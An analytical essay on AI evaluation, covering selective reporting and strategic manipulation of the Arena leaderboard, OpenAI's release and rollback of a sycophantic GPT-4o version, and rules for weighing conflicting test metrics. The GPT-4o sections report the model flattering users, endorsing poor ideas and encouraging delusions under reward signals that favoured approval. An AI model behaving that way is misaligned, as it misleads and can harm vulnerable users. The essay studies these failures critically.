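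Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so those features probably don't explain most of the gap between the two versions. Voters may also have liked the experimental version's tone or found its answers better.

### The best of 27 versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 unnamed model variants on Arena's main site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on its leaderboard for questions about images. Google tested 10 variants on the main site between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none. Companies saw the scores privately and didn't have to publish them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles.

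Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests N equally good variants, and each score has a random error that follows a bell curve with standard error σ. On average,

highest score = true score + σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 votes per variant, the best of 27 will appear about 20 points above its true level. Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only another two or three points.

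Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice on LMArena's live site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that this gap was within the margin of error. With margins of about 21 points either way, two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average. But a company that always published the higher score would still gain about 6 points on average without improving its model.

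### Do fresh votes remove the advantage?

The main dispute was over how much the advantage grows with more variants. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and put the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants' scores vary. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14, so LMArena's figure is plausible. Random error alone would produce a 100-point gain from 10 variants only if each variant had about 30 votes.

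Real variants differ in quality, though, so choosing the highest score also tends to find a better model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's side of the dispute, distinguishes this real gain from the random one and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies choose between variants. If the variants' true levels have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same as the random error, the highest-scoring of 27 will score about 28 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will come from a real difference in quality.

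LMArena's strongest argument is that fresh votes remove the random part of the advantage. This is true if the site discards the votes from private testing, and Hays and colleagues state the same condition. If the site pools old and new votes, the advantage shrinks only as the old votes become a smaller share of the total. In the example with 1,200 test votes, a 20-point advantage would fall to about 7.5 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to 2 points after 10,800.

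Before the dispute, LMArena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from testing, so its score at launch could be based entirely on test votes. If 27 equally good variants each received 2,000 votes, the highest score would be about 16 points too high. A 16-point lead means winning only 52.3% of battles, but it could raise a model five places, because neighbouring models in the top 20 were about 3 points apart on average in early 2026. New votes would correct the ranking, but perhaps only after the launch publicity.

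Luck on this scale can't explain Llama 4's ranking. If models were spaced about as closely in 2025, the 30 places between its two versions would be roughly 90 points. Arena's visitors evidently did prefer the experimental version.

### What access to Arena's data is worth

Private tests also give companies data, because a company that runs its own model can record all the prompts that visitors send it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. On some days, one model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a startup, took part in more than 3.3% of a day's battles.

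A company whose models appear in more battles sees more prompts, so it knows better what visitors will ask next month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The extra battles don't by themselves raise a model's score, because the Bradley-Terry fit allows for how often models meet.

Singh and colleagues estimated the value of this data by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena data in the training mix. An LLM judge compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The researchers also tested each version's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

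| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned to do well on one test instead of improving in general. That may be right, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model gives clearer explanations or more useful advice. Open-ended prompts from another product's users would have been a better check.

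LMArena also answered the paper's other criticisms:

| Criticism | LMArena's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy let favoured companies test many variants | The testing policy had been public since March 2024, any company could submit variants, and Cohere had tested nine | LMArena promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, so some companies may not have known |
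| Open models received only 8.8% of the data | The correct figure is 40.9% | The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama. With them, the published paper's own estimate is 38.6% |
| Leading companies' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience | The practice is not in dispute, and it gives those companies more data |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard is a fixed test with an LLM judge and no human votes | LMArena is right that this doesn't show the same gain on the live site |
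| The site had quietly retired 205 of 243 models but officially listed only 47 | It would mark retired models clearly | Arena now keeps a public list |

### Arena's testing rules in 2026

The rules on private testing have become stricter. Under the policy of May 2025, LMArena (2025) marked a new model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than 10 models had been in private testing at the same time. Since September 2025, Arena has tagged every model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes.

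Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the later rules:

- A company may test several unreleased variants, as far as Arena has capacity. It gets the results privately and can withdraw a variant.
- A company can have a score listed up to two weeks before general release, but only if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.
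- The released model must stay available for at least 30 days.
- Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

The rule about identical models addresses what went wrong with Llama 4, and a smaller change closes a related gap. In April 2026, Arena still let a company choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for a public model, which could have made the model behave differently on the site than it did for customers. The later version of the policy no longer includes that permission.

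Arena has not adopted the first two recommendations from Singh and colleagues, to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. It also doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough, or whether it drops the test votes when it removes the tag. It can drop old votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

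### Strategic votes, entries and prompts

Private testing takes advantage of random error in honest votes. A company or its supporters could also try to change which votes Arena collects. Fleisig and colleagues simulated three ways of doing this using more than 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models, without trying to manipulate the live site.

| Strategy | What the manipulator does | Largest gain |
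|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes to help one model, whichever answer is better | 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Enters copies of a model that pulls down a rival | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | Asks the kinds of questions that one model answers unusually well | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Does both | 45 places |

The typical gains were smaller. Strategic nomination usually moved a model up one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than 10 places in the combined attack. The voting and prompting simulations allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes or prompts, about a tenth of the data, but gaining two or three places by strategic voting took fewer than 2,000 votes.

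All three strategies exploit the fact that the Bradley-Terry fit follows the Borda count. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer model B to model A, and someone then enters model C. A's 45 supporters rank C between A and B, and B's 55 supporters rank it last. If a model gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it, A gets 145 points, B gets 110 and C gets 45. A takes first place, although it would still lose to B by 55 votes to 45.

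Strategic voting works for a similar reason. If someone votes for a weak model against B, B's score falls and A moves closer to overtaking it, even though A wasn't in that battle.

Strategic prompting can raise a model's rank even if every vote is honest. Suppose model A beats model B on 45% of ordinary prompts but on 80% of prompts in Hungarian. If A's supporters raise the share of Hungarian prompts from 1% to 20%, A's overall win rate rises from about 45% to 52%. In the simulation, extra Hungarian prompts moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd place to 18th. When prompts were grouped by features such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, the largest gain was 14 places.

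A company can also enter copies of its own model. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%, because each copy's score has its own random error. Hays and colleagues simulated Arena's January 2026 leaderboards and found that one extra copy could move some models up seven places or more. The advantage would disappear with unlimited votes, but Arena has few votes for each pair of models.

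These results come from simulations, and the live site would be harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On the text leaderboard, which has 5 million votes, an attacker would need about 100,000 manipulated votes instead of 2,000. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier targets because they have about as many votes as the simulated one.

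Strategic voters also have to know which model wrote which answer and get past Arena's vote filters, bot detection and daily limit on votes from each network address. Arena limits strategic nomination by listing only publicly available models submitted by the companies that made them, so nobody could simply enter ten copies of a competitor's model.

### What the proposed defences would cost

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving less weight to results among low-ranked models by blending the ordinary weights with weights of 1/r for a model in rank r. With the best blend, the largest gain from strategic nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. Using only the new weights raised the average gain to 4.39. So the method reduces the largest gain without making small manipulations harder, and it changes the ranking somewhat even when nobody is cheating.

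A leaderboard could counter strategic prompting by dividing prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group a fixed weight. Extra Hungarian prompts would then make the Hungarian result more precise without increasing its influence on the overall ranking. But with equal weights, a language with 20 votes would count as much as English, and a few dozen dishonest votes could decide that language's result. A company running its own comparison can avoid this by setting the weights in advance to match what its customers ask.

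Checking voters is the most direct defence against strategic voting. Arena could require people to log in, look for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and stop people from viewing many battles without voting. But requiring a login would probably put off some honest visitors, and Fleisig and colleagues admit that manipulation spread across a large group would still be hard to detect.

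To keep companies from gaining an advantage by entering copies of the same model, Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its company had ranked above it. Suppose two identical copies score 1480 and 1495 by chance. If the company ranked the higher-scoring copy first, its best score is 1495, but if it ranked the other one first, both copies get 1480. The company can't know beforehand which copy will score higher, so entering two is no better on average than entering one.

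Under this scheme, an honest mistake in the company's ranking can lower a good model's score to that of a worse one. Hays and colleagues therefore also offer a version that ignores the company's ranking when the votes clearly contradict it. Neither version would stop strategic voting or prompting.

### Which kinds of gaming can rules prevent?

Fraud gives the leaderboard false information, such as insincere votes or answers from a special model passed off as the one on sale. Arena can forbid both, but the ban on passing off models is much easier to enforce. Anyone can compare the released model's answers with those given under its name on the site, whereas an insincere vote looks the same as a sincere vote from someone with unusual taste.

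With selective reporting, every score is genuine but the public sees only the best ones. Arena could end this by publishing all the scores, since it already has them. Companies might then test fewer early versions, which would make Arena less useful for finding out what works. A milder remedy would be to drop the test votes, which would correct the inflated score, but readers still wouldn't know how many versions the company had tried.

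Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 was closer to selective reporting than to fraud, because Meta mentioned that the version it entered was experimental. Still, few readers would have guessed how differently the public version would rank. Strategic prompting is also hard to classify, because the votes are honest but someone with an interest in the result has chosen the questions.

Rules can do little to stop a company from learning what voters like, training a model to provide it and releasing that same model. If Meta had released the experimental version, its second place would have been legitimate. The Decoder quotes Arena's view that it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable as long as people vote for what serves them. But voters also reward length and a cheerful tone, and they often can't check the facts, so a company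 could rise in the ranking within the rules with a model that makes more mistakes.

A company that uses votes to choose among 27 variants can guard against this by using the votes only to make a shortlist. The top few variants will probably be too close for votes to separate anyway. The company can then choose among them by measuring something voters can't judge at a glance, such as how often each variant gives customers wrong information.

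## What happened when OpenAI released the version its test users liked?

In April 2025, OpenAI chose among several versions of ChatGPT, partly based on which one test users preferred. It released that version to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

Two accounts explain how this happened. OpenAI published its own, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. The other, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

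### How OpenAI built and chose the update

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included better use of memory (what ChatGPT remembers about a user), fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

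Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new signal gets 20% of the weight, the honest answer still scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. The result is the same if the team separately tests a second new signal with the same scores and weight. But if the team adds both, the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

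Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, to choose a version to release, OpenAI's engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. It says it did so because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and admits that this was "the wrong call".

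The two accounts agree on the outline but differ in emphasis:

| | OpenAI | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the version seemed to like it | Users also came back daily more often |
| Testers' warning | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" | The team set up a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, to discuss sycophancy |
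| Cause | Several changes combined, including the thumbs signal | Too much weight on exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | More balanced | Also sycophantic |

The most important difference between the accounts is whether the testers named the fault. If they did, the managers overruled a specific warning, but the managers had little to go on if they heard only that the tone was odd. Both accounts could be literally true, since a discussion on Slack may never have become a formal test result.

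### Three days in public

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users started complaining right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell someone it was proud of them for coming off their medication. The screenshot may leave out what the user typed earlier, but many users made similar complaints.

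By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which was quicker than replacing the model. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the older version back and that paying users should get it later that day.

The A/B test may have been right about what people liked, despite the backlash. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH, and those users may not have been typical. Someone may also enjoy a compliment from ChatGPT but think less of it after seeing screenshots of ChatGPT praising everyone else just as highly. The test could not detect that second reaction because its users mostly saw only their own conversations.

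### Why each check missed the fault

The offline evaluations looked good because none of those OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. They covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The risk was already known. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, ruled out sycophancy, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the release process.

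Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. A person who asks whether to quit their job and gets an enthusiastic yes isn't malicious, so those tests would not have caught the problem.

The A/B test mainly measured whether people liked the model. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Flattery can improve all three, since people in experiments rated sycophantic answers higher and said they were more likely to return. The thumbs ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ones. Choosing the best-liked of a handful of candidates may then have favoured flattery a second time.

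An average would also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused them. In a test with 100,000 users per version, that would be about 70 people in each group. Even if all 70 stopped using ChatGPT after a bad experience, the return rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. If about 40% of users normally return, that drop would be well within the margin of error on the difference between the versions, which would be roughly 0.4 points. If these people instead came back more often because the chatbot encouraged their delusions, the harm would slightly raise the return rate and be counted as an improvement.

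Of these checks, only the vibe check picked up the problem, but the testers could only advise on a release, not block it. Their opinion was hard to weigh against measured gains in user preference and daily returns. OpenAI has since said that the testers were picking up on a "blind spot" in its other measures.

### The version that came back

OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. It calls GG's responses "more balanced", and compared with HH's they probably were. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further, because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

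So the rollback removed the worst version but not the underlying problem. The newspaper identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some people might have become ill without it. But HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for conversations that lasted weeks or months.

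### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight and let users choose from several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure, because by then bad advice may have gone wrong. But it still measures approval, and someone who has grown dependent on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied for years.

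The longer account in May changed the release process itself:

- Behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, can block a launch even if the A/B test looks good and the evidence is only a proxy or a tester's judgement.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

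The first change matters most because it gives testers' doubts a formal role. A new sycophancy test would catch this fault if it came back, but the next fault may be one nobody has written a test for. OpenAI also committed to questioning metrics that conflict with hands-on testing, but it did not say how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a release.

### Growth goals and a retired model

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. That same month, OpenAI said it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for.

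In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Turley's message is more worrying than the goal because it tied the concern about growth to the safer model's lack of appeal, when a company can also gain users by making its product faster or more accurate.

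Altman sent a memo in December, after Google released a strong competitor. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of Arena's leaderboard. Tangermann takes this to mean more engagement even if that meant more sycophancy, but "better use" could also mean learning from thumbs-down ratings without rewarding flattery. Still, OpenAI was again setting goals in terms of user signals and preference votes, eight months after it had misjudged a release by relying on them.

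OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model. Some users begged Altman to keep it, and others tried to build their own copies. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still used it every day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If the 0.1% refers to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it would be 800,000. The percentage understates the model's appeal to people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restricted it to paying users.

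Users' attachment to the model shows that they valued it, but not whether it was good for them. One psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, but that some users could grieve for it as they would for a friend. A product team would see the same daily visits in both cases.

OpenAI had to correct another habit besides flattery. According to TechRound, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as ending an answer by hinting at three more things the user would want to know. Testers had complained in 2025 that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, and the teasers look like a milder form of the same fault. TechRound doesn't establish why they appeared, so they may not have come from training on engagement.

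### OpenAI's release tests in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was testing for more of these problems before release. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method, published in June, that replays past conversations using a candidate model to estimate how it will behave after launch. This would help with a fault like HH's, because real conversations include many doubtful business ideas and family quarrels. But people still have to decide which faults to look for in the answers.

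Two months later, OpenAI again had to decide whether to release a model when the evidence conflicted. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a new default ChatGPT model, compares it with its predecessor in long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, did significantly worse on self-harm. But in online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

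As in 2025, a favourable live test outweighed a warning, but this one measured the harm in question as well as user satisfaction. How reassuring the result is depends on the size of the test. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a bad response, a test with 100,000 conversations per version would find about ten such conversations for each version. It could easily miss a 50% increase, because a difference between 10 and 15 can be due to chance.

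The GPT-5.6 report includes results for emotional reliance but no separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, published on 7 October 2026, has sections on mental health and on deceiving users. That same month, PCWPlus' Hungarian article *Egy korszak véget ér* covered ChatGPT's sycophancy using figures from the launch of GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

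Those are large improvements, and they are more credible because the tests and the measurements of real use agree. But OpenAI produced both, and both compare GPT-5 with a model known for flattery. Neither covers the GPT-6 models that people use now. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, reports that some users think the flattery is as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle the question, and users may have become quicker to notice flattery.

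### A gap in testing or a conflict of interest?

On one reading, OpenAI lacked a test, added it and largely fixed the problem. The programmer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's May account to a good postmortem of a technical outage, in which engineers explain what failed and how they will prevent a repeat. The fall in sycophancy with GPT-5 supports this reading. So does OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, which Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as intended) that could block even internal use.

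The backlash of April 2025 also suggests that honesty and growth don't always conflict. Blatant flattery embarrassed OpenAI and annoyed some of its most enthusiastic users, so the company had a commercial reason to remove it.

On the other reading, the missing test was a symptom of OpenAI's need for more people to return every day. A company with that need will keep finding that people return to whatever pleases them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI gave more weight to immediate satisfaction than to potentially harmful outcomes. What OpenAI did after April gives this reading some support. It kept GG for its other strengths, brought GPT-4o back when users protested, and treated the safer model's weaker appeal as a competitive problem.

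Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry, not just OpenAI, and that fully fixing it would take bigger changes to how developers train models. A Stanford University study gives that view some support. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, on the Russian site TechInsider, that the researchers found nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper to describe them. Three had got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. That fits a conflict between pleasing people and serving them, but it doesn't prove that growth targets are responsible, because training on human votes could have the same effect at a company with no such targets.

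The missing test and the testers' lack of power are enough to explain how HH was released in April 2025, but not why OpenAI kept returning to the same trade-off after promising to fix both. The second reading is more convincing on that point. Better evidence would be a case where OpenAI rejected a version for flattering people even though more of them came back to it. GPT-6.1 Astra isn't clearly such a case, because a model can fail a safety review for reasons unrelated to flattery.

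## How can a team decide whether to release a version when the measures disagree?

When OpenAI considered releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had to decide after testing how to weigh the testers' doubts against the users' approval. A team can instead choose a decision rule before testing. It can combine the measures into one weighted score, pick a main measure and limit how much the others may worsen, or let expert reviewers block a release.

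### One weighted score

Companies that run many A/B tests often judge them by a single measure, called the overall evaluation criterion. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments, recommends this approach and allows the measure to be a weighted combination of several others. Bing, for example, weighs revenue against user-experience measures such as sessions per user, because revenue alone would reward filling the page with ads.

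The main advantage of a single weighted score is that managers argue about the trade-off once, rather than after every test, when they already know which version each set of weights would favour. Kohavi and colleagues made this point in a 2009 paper quoted in Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Overall Evaluation Criterion" mean?*

In the invented customer-support example, version B raised the share of drafts that staff sent unedited from 55% to 62%, but the share of customers who wrote back with the same problem also rose, from 21% to 24%. A simple weighted score is

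score of B = w × (rise in unedited drafts) − (1 − w) × (rise in repeat contacts)

With equal weights, version B scores 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = +2, and the company releases it. If repeat contacts get 80% of the weight, B scores 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 3 = −1, and the company keeps version A. The decision changes when repeat contacts get 70% of the weight, where B scores 0.

Equal weights can favor different versions depending on the units. In relative terms, unedited drafts rose by 12.7% and repeat contacts by 14.3%. With equal weights, these changes give B a score of −0.8, so A wins even though the data are the same.

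It makes more sense to base the weights on the burden each event creates. For every 1,000 messages, B avoids 70 edits and adds 30 repeat contacts, so it comes out ahead if a repeat contact is less than about 2.3 times (70/30) as burdensome as an edit. Suppose an edit takes two minutes. If a repeat contact takes staff four minutes, B saves them 20 minutes per 1,000 messages, but if it takes six, B adds 40 minutes. Counting one minute of the customer's own time on top of the four would also favour A.

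### Who chooses the weights?

Whoever decides which downsides to count is choosing the weights, even if they never write down a number. Sometimes a team uses default weights. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) combines two estimates of whether a new ranking is better and gives each a weight of 0.5. Equal weights are reasonable for two estimates of the same effect, but harder to defend when one measure reflects staff time and the other customers' trouble. The choice of measures also affects the weighting. If the support company added the staff's blind votes as a third equal measure, two-thirds of the score would reflect what staff like.

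Anthropic changed its mind about such a trade-off in its coding tool, Claude Code. Letting a model reason for longer usually improves its work but makes people wait. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in Anthropic's internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort than at high effort, but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default in March 2026, then reversed the change in April after users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. The tests may have measured both effects correctly, and Anthropic may have given speed more weight than those users did. But most users had stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. They may have been content, or they may not have noticed the setting, so the complaints don't show what the majority wanted.

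On a public leaderboard, the mix of prompts determines how much each kind of task counts in the overall ranking. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis.

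Jung and colleagues propose letting users choose and weight the categories themselves, and they built a prototype that recalculates the ranking to match. Of the ten people who tried it, one was choosing a model for teaching maths and left out topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate in one category because it came from very few votes.

This gives the choice to the people who will use the model, but Jung and colleagues warn that these users' weights may reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. Someone with a favourite model could also adjust the weights until it wins. Changing the weights doesn't correct mistaken votes either. On maths questions where language models judged only one of the two answers correct, voters who picked a winner chose that answer 74% of the time.

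### A main measure with guardrails

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse, whatever the main measure does. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule at the streaming company Spotify. A team should release a change only if:

- at least one success metric has significantly improved;
- for every guardrail metric, the data rule out a decline larger than a margin set in advance (a non-inferiority test);
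- no metric has significantly worsened;
- the experiment passes its quality checks, such as whether each group has the expected number of users.

In one example, the team wants people to play more music and uses time spent on podcasts as the guardrail. Under this rule, a large gain in music can't make up for a serious loss in podcasts, as it could with a weighted score.

A non-inferiority test is stricter than checking for significant harm. If the support company had tested only 500 messages per version, the 3-point rise in repeat contacts would have a 95% interval from about −2 to 8 points. The company could truthfully report no significant harm because the interval includes zero, but B would fail a guardrail with a 2-point margin because the interval extends well above 2. A team that checks only for significant harm can approve almost any version by running a small test.

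However, a long list of guardrails can block good versions. If each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the change passes all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by making each test more sensitive. With one success metric and ten guardrails, an 80% chance of approving a good change requires a 98.2% chance of passing each test, which takes about 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance on each. Dropping a few guardrails may be easier than recruiting the extra users.

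Guardrails also require a team to weigh the measures against each other, because someone has to set the margins. A 2-point margin on repeat contacts means the company will accept up to 20 more of them per 1,000 messages in return for an improvement on another measure.

### A veto for expert reviewers

Reviewers can notice faults that no metric covers, as OpenAI's testers did. But product teams are often wrong about what will work. *Introduction and Motivation* reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. That is a good reason not to let experts choose a version by instinct, but a weaker reason to ignore a fault they have found, because recognising a bad answer is easier than predicting what millions of users will do.

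Giving reviewers a veto also blocks some sound versions. Suppose one version in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers object to 80% of the faulty versions and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 versions, they would object to 8 faulty ones and 9 sound ones. Rejecting all 17 would waste the work that went into the 9 sound versions, but overruling every objection would release the 8 faulty ones.

A sensible compromise is to let an objection delay the release while the team investigates. The reviewers supply examples of the fault, and the team counts how often it occurs in the old and new versions. If reviewers can only say that a version feels off, the team should read more of its conversations. OpenAI has promised to go further and let testers' doubts block a launch, which may be necessary for rare, serious harms.

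### Reading transcripts and counting failures

Practitioners call this kind of reading "error analysis". The guide at hamel.dev recommends that someone who knows the subject read records of real conversations, including any searches or actions the system performed, and briefly note the first thing that went wrong in each. The reader then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the failures in it. They continue until new conversations show no new kinds of failure, which usually takes at least 100 conversations. An AI agent can help find similar cases, but the guide advises reading the first 30 conversations without one because its suggestions can bias the reader.

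The notes come before any detailed rubric because people partly work out what they want by looking at outputs. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes this process at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry. Awkward conversations, failures to hand over to a person when necessary, and trouble with rescheduling accounted for more than 60% of the problems. The assistant often failed when users said things like "two weeks from now". After the team sorted these failures by type and wrote tests for them, the success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%.

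A general "helpfulness" score would probably not have shown the team that dates were a problem. But Husain is a consultant who teaches this method, and he chose to tell this success story. The 95% figure also covers only the fault the team was working on, and doesn't show whether more people rented an apartment.

Some failures don't need their own test. If the assistant's replies are too long because nobody told it to keep them short, adding that instruction may solve the problem. For failures that persist, a program can check simple facts, such as whether the booked date matches the requested one. Deciding whether a conversation needed a human requires an LLM judge, and hamel.dev recommends checking the judge against 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure.

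The guide suggests combining the tests by calculating the share of examples that pass all of them, with a separate figure for the tests whose failure should block a release. It discourages complicated weighted scores, because a rise in the score from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what got better for users.

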